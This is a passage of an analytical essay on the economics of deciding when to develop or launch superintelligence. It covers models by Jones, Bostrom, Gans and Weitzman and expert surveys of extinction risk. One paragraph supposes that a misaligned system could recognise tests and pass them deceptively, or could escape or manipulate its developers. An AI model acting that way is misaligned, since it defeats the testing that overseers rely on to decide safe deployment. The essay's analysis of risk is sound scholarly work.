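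The illustration also assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime. If a rival is certain to launch an equally dangerous system during the delay, a careful government's test protects no one.

### Learning with and without adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman study the same trade-off for a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, which do more damage the more capable it has become. After a disaster, the sectors using it try to switch back, but each has some chance of being unable to.

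Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and that, if it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten quiet years the 20 percent has fallen to 8.4 percent, and after twenty it has fallen to 3.3 percent. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × L

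where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive, η is the chance of being unable to go back, and L is the loss to a sector that is stuck. If every sector could go back, η would be zero, and each should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. If some could not, the least dangerous sectors should go first and the others should follow as μ falls. Under fairly weak conditions the best path is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

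In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. This is partly because the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits in the future, so a short delay gives up little of their total value. Private firms will adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

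In this model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and shows that the conclusion can reverse without it. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted.

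Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology brings benefits of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If nobody could learn whether the technology was harmful, adoption would make sense only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, full adoption loses an expected 0.2 in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful, which staying out would not. If the technology is harmful, people withdraw it. If it is safe, which is 70 percent likely, they keep it and gain 0.9. The expected total is 0.63 − 0.2 = 0.43, so society should adopt the technology everywhere at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

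If nobody can withdraw the technology, society should be more cautious. It should adopt nothing at a 30 percent chance of harm, start with a little under half of the possible uses at 26 percent, and start with about two-thirds at 20 percent. Irreversibility therefore slows adoption in both models, but in Gans's model some early use can still be worthwhile because people cannot learn without it.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. The argument is convincing for these harms, since people can observe them on a small scale and respond. It does not support launching a superintelligence to find out whether anyone can control it, and Gans does not claim that it does. He separates the harms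 he studies from fears of catastrophe, which he thinks mostly concern future systems.

The quiet years in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would not provide much reassurance about a superintelligence either. In the model, greater capability makes a disaster larger but not more likely. If the danger begins only when a system becomes able to evade control, people would learn little about it from many years of experience with weaker systems. They would need evidence about the dangerous system itself before releasing it.

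### How much risk faster growth would justify

Some people may accept the gamble without further evidence if the prize is large enough. Before he studied safety spending, Charles Jones modelled that choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everybody. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained. They should go on until

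v(c) = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is now about 6. With g / δ = 10, people should use the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. If the annual risk were 2 percent, g / δ would be 5, which is already below 6, and they should never switch it on.

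How soon they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

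A one-in-three chance of extinction is therefore worth taking if γ is 1 but far too high if γ is 2. Jones, like many macroeconomists, prefers values above 1. With γ at 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is now for the average American.

In a second model the whole risk comes at once, when people switch the AI on. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting if the AI speeds up growth, and if it also halves mortality:

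| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, halving mortality matters far more than unlimited wealth. Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction, so it does not lose value as extra consumption does. A rough calculation that ignores wealth gives nearly the same answer. Jones discounts the future at an effective 1 percent a year, and mortality adds another 1 percent, so a life is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50 discounted years. Halving mortality raises this to 1 / 0.015, or about 67. Risking 50 years to get 67 is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25 percent.

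In this model, caring more about the future can make people either more or less cautious. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same. But if the AI halves mortality, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation also lives longer and the population becomes larger.

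That last figure depends on the assumptions that death rates never improve without the AI and that people must either use it now or do without it for ever. A safer launch a few decades later would bring most of the same gains to future generations. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen, but he leaves others to work out how long the delay should be.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

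The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to existential risk from AI, examines when to build superintelligence in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence will still die, at a rate of about 170,000 a day worldwide.

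His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. An average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence led to cures for ageing, everyone might face the annual death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

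(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the annual chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. The break-even condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If success extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years were also twice as good. Discounting at 3 percent, the rate Bostrom uses later in the paper, lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are then too distant to count for much.

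The 97 percent figure also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, which few people face. Anyone who can launch now can usually launch later, and if safety research is making progress, the risk will be lower by then.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model adds that option. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety work continues, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Waiting another year lowers the risk p by about r × p. It also gives each person a chance m₀ of dying first, which is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded. The best moment to launch is when the two balance:

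r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

(The small term m₁ reflects the year of life that people enjoy while they wait.) Solving for time gives the best delay:

t* = (1 / r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, the formula produces these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
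|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| *Launch when the risk is at or below* | *69%* | *32%* | *19%* | *3%* |

(The percentages in the top row are relative, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 50 percent to 45 percent.)

The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress soon finishes the work and very slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting. More disturbingly, the bottom row shows that with progress of 5 percent a year, the best time for the people in this model to launch is when there is still almost a one-in-three chance that everyone will die.

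The best delay also depends on the discount rate and how good success would be. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting the future at 3 percent extends it to 11.3 years. If, with the same discounting, life after a successful launch is twice as good, the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years. If there is no discounting and success adds only 20 years of life, the best delay is 19.5 years.

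Bostrom also allows for people who would refuse to bet a normal lifespan on a very long one, even at favourable odds. This lengthens the delays, but not dramatically. His adjustment is mild, with a γ of 0.26 for years of life. Jones's much larger values of γ apply to consumption, which is why he can be so cautious about wealth and still accept large risks for longer lives.

### A pause late in development

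Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects only moderate progress while researchers have to study weaker systems, then a burst once they can examine the actual system. In his more detailed model, the risk falls very quickly for the first weeks or months after a superintelligence becomes possible, and fairly quickly for about another year. Progress then slows as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

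Under these assumptions, a delay is most valuable just before deployment, and the best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years. In many cases it is also best to reach that stage sooner than the world otherwise would. Bostrom's motto for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He then adds tests, which turn a fixed delay into the kind of option described earlier. Nobody knows the initial risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone therefore has an 80 percent chance of passing a test. Even these weak tests help, because developers can launch earlier after repeated passes and later after failures. Unless the system started out very dangerous, the best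 policy typically leads to a launch within a year or two.

The case for a late pause depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a superintelligence. One is that the system can do no harm until people deploy it. If it could escape or manipulate its developers while they were studying it, the irreversible step would be building it, and hurrying to build it would be a mistake. The other is that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. A misaligned system that behaves well because it recognises a test might pass every time. In the invented example above, a test had to catch about 13 percent of dangerous systems to be worth waiting for, and sufficient deception could push the share caught below that.

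### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations and any risks or benefits that most educated people would find outlandish, such as those involving aliens or the moral status of digital minds. The models also assume that one decision-maker can choose the launch date, whereas in practice several companies and governments are competing.

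He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to less careful companies or countries. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He thinks a leading developer could avoid many of these problems by using up part of its lead, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. He thinks government moratoria and international bans carry more of these dangers.

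Other advances could also change the timing. More people would die during a delay if near-superintelligent systems made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, and fewer would die if researchers found effective treatments for ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at today's death rates. Some critics think he should have estimated the likelihood of such a breakthrough and built it into his main results.

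### Objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own thinking about AI, sharply criticizes Bostrom's paper. He has three main complaints. The first is that the models measure wellbeing and ignore most of what people want. He doubts that an average person offered a thousand-year life would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. The second is that the paper does not mention consent, which he thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population. The third is that postponing the analysis of future generations lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation.

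Häggström is right that the missing analysis matters, but Bostrom is open about the omission. The paper's subtitle refers to existing people, and its introduction explains the restriction. He has answered similar criticism from others by saying that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also points out, correctly, that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But as his critics reply, voters and governments might still care whether such people ever exist.

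Bostrom accepts that, even on a person-affecting view, a grandmother with little time left might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake. But young people also care about their parents and grandparents, who do not have time to wait, and he thinks the two concerns might roughly cancel out.

Even after accounting for people's concern for their relatives, children and old people would still disagree about when to launch. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the timing formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch after about four months, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years. A real child should probably want to wait even longer, since children are unlikely to die in the next few decades. Any single date therefore sacrifices some people's interests to others'. Bostrom argues that if policy gives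 priority to the worst off, the date should be earlier, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

That argument assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. Suppose instead that only a tenth of the population received the treatments and everyone else still had 40 years to live. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be (0.1 × 1,400) + (0.9 × 40) = 176 years, and launching would raise the average as long as the risk was below 77 percent. Nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years. Bostrom recognises that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but he treats the question as outside his paper's scope.

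A related objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. In the simple model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, with very long lives for the rest. Most people would consider the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to the first, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom has replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether a risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that it would produce very unequal outcomes. These are good reasons not to treat life expectancy as a decision rule, and they also apply to his more elaborate models.

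### Large budgets and early launches

Jones's later work on safety spending also leaves out future generations, and it supports spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year to reduce a 1 percent risk. Bostrom's formula supports launching a system that still has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. Both conclusions follow from valuing the lives of people alive today very highly.

Jones and Bostrom can both be right because their models require people to give up different things for safety. In Jones's spending model, the AI arrives on a fixed date and people pay for safety with money, which matters little to them compared with their lives. In Bostrom's, they have to wait for safety, and about 2.5 percent of them die each year. Someone who cares only about existing people should therefore spend heavily on safety but be reluctant to wait for it. Better-funded research could also bring the launch forward.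 In Bostrom's formula, if the starting risk is 50 percent and research reduces it by 50 percent a year instead of 5 percent, the best launch date comes almost five years sooner and the risk at launch is 3 percent instead of 32 percent.

Giving weight to future generations increases the budget but usually delays the launch. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, ordinary deaths during the wait are no reason to hurry, because other people will be born. The only reason to hurry is that something else might wipe out humanity first. Suppose this background risk is 0.1 percent a year, another invented figure, and the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The best policy is then to launch after about 38 years, when the launch risk is below 1 percent. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be best from this perspective.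 If only people alive today count, the best delay is 9.4 years for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.

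## Probabilities that cannot be measured

Jones and Bostrom work out what people should do given a known level of risk, so applying their results requires an estimate of that risk. In Jones's spending model, a 1 percent risk of extinction justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year, while a 0.1 percent risk justifies spending nothing. When experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model for estimating them, economists call this deep, or Knightian, uncertainty.

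### Where probabilities come from

A forecaster can base a probability on past frequencies, on a model of how the event would happen, or on judgement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, examine all three in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

Car insurers can estimate the probability of an accident well from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. The rarer the event, the harder it is to choose the class. When forecasters considered a Greek exit from the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left, but they could compare it with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. People have suggested comparing human extinction caused by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None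 of these shows how likely developers are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

When there are no past cases, researchers can sometimes estimate an event's probability from a model of what causes it. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilization, yet scientists can estimate how often one should happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones, and they have used data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects the design of an AI system to the chance that people lose control of it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control it.

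Forecasters must then rely on judgement. Judgement can be very useful, since some people have excellent records at predicting elections and international crises, but they built those records on questions that were soon answered.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI poses a harder problem than the one Knight described. Regulators who assess a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. Analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, so they could not calculate the total risk even if they had a probability for each harm they listed.

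### What experts have estimated

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading journals or conferences. The group ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers and about 10 percent replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

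In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. They spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. Their estimates predate GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest.

Two recent projects asked about smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question about major harm that the institute asked its standing panels in May and June 2026.

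| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | That future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | That AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half of answers 0.25% to 12% |
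| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Median 0.38%; middle half of answers from almost zero to 1% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | For each of 24 AI risks, a catastrophe by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| AI experts and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | That an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Medians 62% and 70% |

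The last two rows describe harms short of extinction. A bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, and according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the Delphi panel also counted civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Even the AI Impacts question includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers considerably. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that in 2023, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10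 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The lower figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example.

Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. Researchers had given a median of 5 percent to almost the same question, but the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Nine in ten of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey did not answer, and their views may differ from those of the researchers who did. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its method seem weaker than it is.

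### How the disagreement changes the decision

The 2022 estimates can serve as inputs to Jones's spending model. They cover the period to 2100, while Jones considers about ten years, so the table treats them as if they applied to the next decade. All other inputs stay at his baseline.

| Risk of extinction | Whose estimate | Best safety spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | Superforecasters, 25th percentile | 0% |
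| 0.25% | AI experts, 25th percentile | Less than 1% |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, median | About 5% |
| 1% | Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 15.8% |
| 3% | AI experts, median | About 27% |
| 12% | AI experts, 75th percentile | About 41% |

A government could therefore justify spending anything from nothing to two-fifths of national income by choosing a different well-informed forecaster.

The decision to build can change as well. In Jones's earlier model, people with γ at 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for growth of 10 percent a year. The median estimate from AI experts in 2022 was below that limit, which favors switching the AI on, but a quarter of the experts gave estimates above it. If the AI also halved mortality, the same people should accept a risk of up to 29 percent, and nearly all the forecasters' estimates would favor switching it on.

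### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not use these numbers at all. They read the tournament participants' explanations and found a good deal of speculation but few quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone. They do not object to such speculation, but they deny that expressing it as a percentage makes it evidence.

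Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a good track record would help either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better.

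That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough, and about 1,000 would be enough if every event also had a true chance below 1 percent. Skill with rare events is therefore easier to test than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But passing such a test on earthquakes and bank failures would not show that a forecaster could predict what a superintelligence would do.

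They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who wrongly call an event impossible, so it is safer to guess high.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from publishing model weights would harm people who benefit from open models, and it would owe them an explanation. Citing a survey of researchers with a median estimate of 5 percent would be a poor explanation if the researchers cannot explain that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that are useful even if the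 risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

### Refusing to estimate

A government must decide whether to allow a project even when it cannot estimate the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a safety rule would cost the United States $100 billion. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the rule's benefits match its cost if it lowers the chance that all 330 million Americans die by about 1 in 47,000. An official who rejects the rule on cost-benefit grounds must believe that it would lower the risk by less than that, or would do some further harm. She therefore makes an implicit judgement about the probability of extinction. Decision rules that need no probabilities, such as maximin, might let her avoid that judgement, but they have other drawbacks.

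Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a policy that helps when the risk is negligible ought also to help when it is high.

They anticipate part of this reply. In their view, people who want the state to limit freedom carry the burden of proof, so errors that exaggerate the risk matter more than errors that understate it. This principle is reasonable when an activity mainly affects those who choose it, but it is less persuasive when a company's project might kill people who had no part in it, because those people could reasonably reject the controversial belief that the project is safe.

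Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which a single probability of doom does not show. An analyst can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, but there is no such baseline for AI because the danger comes from what people do. Companies also work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that obey them.

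Unreliable estimates can still be useful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that no objective probability is available but argues that subjective ones help governments set priorities. Researchers can also favour a policy without agreeing on a probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those questioned in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

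Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against treating a survey median as a measurement. A 5 percent risk estimated from crash records and a 5 percent risk based on a guess should lead to different decisions, because new evidence could easily move the guess to 0.1 or 30 percent. This uncertainty makes gathering evidence before an irreversible step more valuable, but it does not show that the step is safe.

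### The dismal theorem

Ignorance about extreme outcomes can also affect a cost-benefit analysis in a more technical way. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem. He wrote mainly about climate change, but included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes.

Suppose that the growth of consumption over the next two centuries follows a bell curve. An analyst who knows the curve's width can mostly ignore the extremes, since the chance of a result six standard deviations below the average is about 1 in a billion. But if she has to estimate the width from ten observations, the true width may be much greater than her estimate. Once she allows for every possible width, the bell curve becomes Student's t-distribution, and the chance rises to about 1 in 15,000. More data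 makes such extremes less likely, but no finite amount makes them as unlikely as under the bell curve, because extreme events are the ones for which she has the least data. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a thick, or fat, tail.

She then has to multiply these probabilities by what the losses would mean to people. In Weitzman's model, the amount people would give up today for one more unit of consumption in the future is

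β × E[c^(−γ)]

where c is future consumption relative to today's, β is the discount factor and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, one more unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now. If consumption falls to a thousandth, it is worth a million times as much. With a thick tail, the probability of such collapses falls more slowly than the value rises, so the expected value has no upper limit.

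In a simpler example with invented numbers, a loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely in one case and only half as likely in the other.

| Size of loss (illustration) | Chance, falling quickly | Added to expected loss | Chance, falling slowly | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
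| 1,000 | 0.000001% | 0.00001 | 0.125% | 1.25 |

If the chance falls quickly, the expected loss settles at about 0.011 and the analyst can ignore the later rows. If it falls slowly, each row adds more than all the earlier ones combined, so the total depends largely on the maximum loss the analyst assumes, which cannot be determined from the data. Assuming that no loss can exceed 1,000 gives a total of 1.56, while raising the limit to 10,000 gives 7.81.

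Weitzman sets the limit with something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilization as a whole. Let M be that value as a multiple of consumption, and q the probability of the catastrophe. With γ at 2, his equations imply that people would give up this share of their consumption to prevent it:

qM / (1 + qM)

| Value of civilization (M) | Share given up if the chance is 0.5% | Share given up if the chance is 1 in 10,000 |
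|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% |

Economists use an M of roughly 100 for one person's life. Weitzman thinks the figure for civilization should be much higher, but he does not claim to know it.

He did not apply the theorem equally to every danger. Astronomers know enough about asteroids to estimate a low probability of a catastrophic impact. With genetically modified crops, countless mutations have already occurred in nature, and few of them took over the wild. Climate change worried him more because nothing like the present release of greenhouse gases seems to have happened before. By the same criteria, superintelligence is closer to climate change than to asteroids, since there are no past cases and little theory to constrain the estimates. Extinction limits the loss in one respect, because the number of deaths cannot exceed the number of people.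 For AI risk, the infinity in the theorem is therefore less of a problem than the choice of M, which raises all the earlier difficulties of pricing extinction.

### Nordhaus's critique and Weitzman's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, objected that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) considers an asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, as Weitzman's original utility function implies, people should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^20, or far smaller. But real societies tolerate tiny risks when eliminating them would be ruinous. Nordhaus concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely so.

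Nordhaus also disputes that the tails are thick. Ice-core records suggest an upper limit on how far a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the planet, which he puts at around 12°C. He also examined large falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were fairly common, but larger ones became rare quickly enough that the theorem would hold only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually assume. These are good arguments about climate change, but neither carries over easily to AI. There is no similar record from which to estimate an upper limit on the effects of superintelligence, and every country in his data had a surviving population and other countries to trade with.

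Nordhaus's point about policy applies better to AI. The theorem concerns how bad the outlook is, but a government needs to know what its actions would change. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect which policy it chooses. Nordhaus still names "robotic enslavement" as one of the exotic possibilities that deserve careful attention.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount and that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by limiting the loss or cutting off the tail. But the result is a large finite number that depends on exactly where she sets the limit or cutoff. He thought economists should show policymakers how much such choices change the conclusions, even if this makes the advice less crisp.

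Nordhaus had also argued that people could wait, learn how severe warming would be and correct their course. Weitzman replied that about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century, so a correction might come too late.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reviews the dispute. Some economists had argued that the theorem was irrelevant to policy because it concerns only the first small sacrifice for the future, and others had objected to the thick tails. Millner shows that modified versions of the theorem survive both objections. For example, the tail can still dominate the choice of policy if people cannot be sure that present sacrifices will protect the future.

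He accepts the criticism of the utility function. With a different function, which he considers plausible, the results are finite and depend much less on the tail. We still cannot settle mathematically how bad a catastrophe is for society, and asking individuals may not settle it either. Millner shows that society's valuation can be infinite even if every person's is finite, because a tiny minority who are extremely averse to risk can dominate the total.

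### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Nordhaus's asteroid illustrates a general weakness of expected value. If the future could contain 10^16 people (an invented figure), lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save an expected 10,000 lives. By expected value, that is better than saving 9,000 people today for certain. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. They think such reasoning has strongly influenced people who work on AI safety.

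Such a calculation is also easy to reverse. A measure with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction might have the same chance of causing it, for instance by delaying a technology that would have stopped a pandemic. No evidence could show which effect was larger. Weitzman rightly warns against treating small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero, but his warning gives no guidance when the same measure might prevent extinction or cause it and both probabilities are imprecise.

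Many people who worry about AI do not need this argument, because they give large probabilities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20 percent probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25 percent. At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun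 at below 0.01 percent.

A risk anywhere near 10 percent is serious even without counting unborn generations. People insure their homes against fires that have a 1-in-300 chance of happening in a year. Someone who doubts the 10 percent figure should therefore challenge the evidence for it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, rather than draw the comparison with Pascal.

Small probabilities do return when a government considers a single measure. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety would need about a 1-in-50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to pay for itself, and no one could verify that chance. But governments often act on even smaller changes in risk. If the braking rule saved the 362 lives a year that NHTSA expected, it would lower the average American's annual risk of death by about 1 in 900,000. Officials can, however, check the rule's effect by counting road deaths afterwards.

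### Attempts to do better

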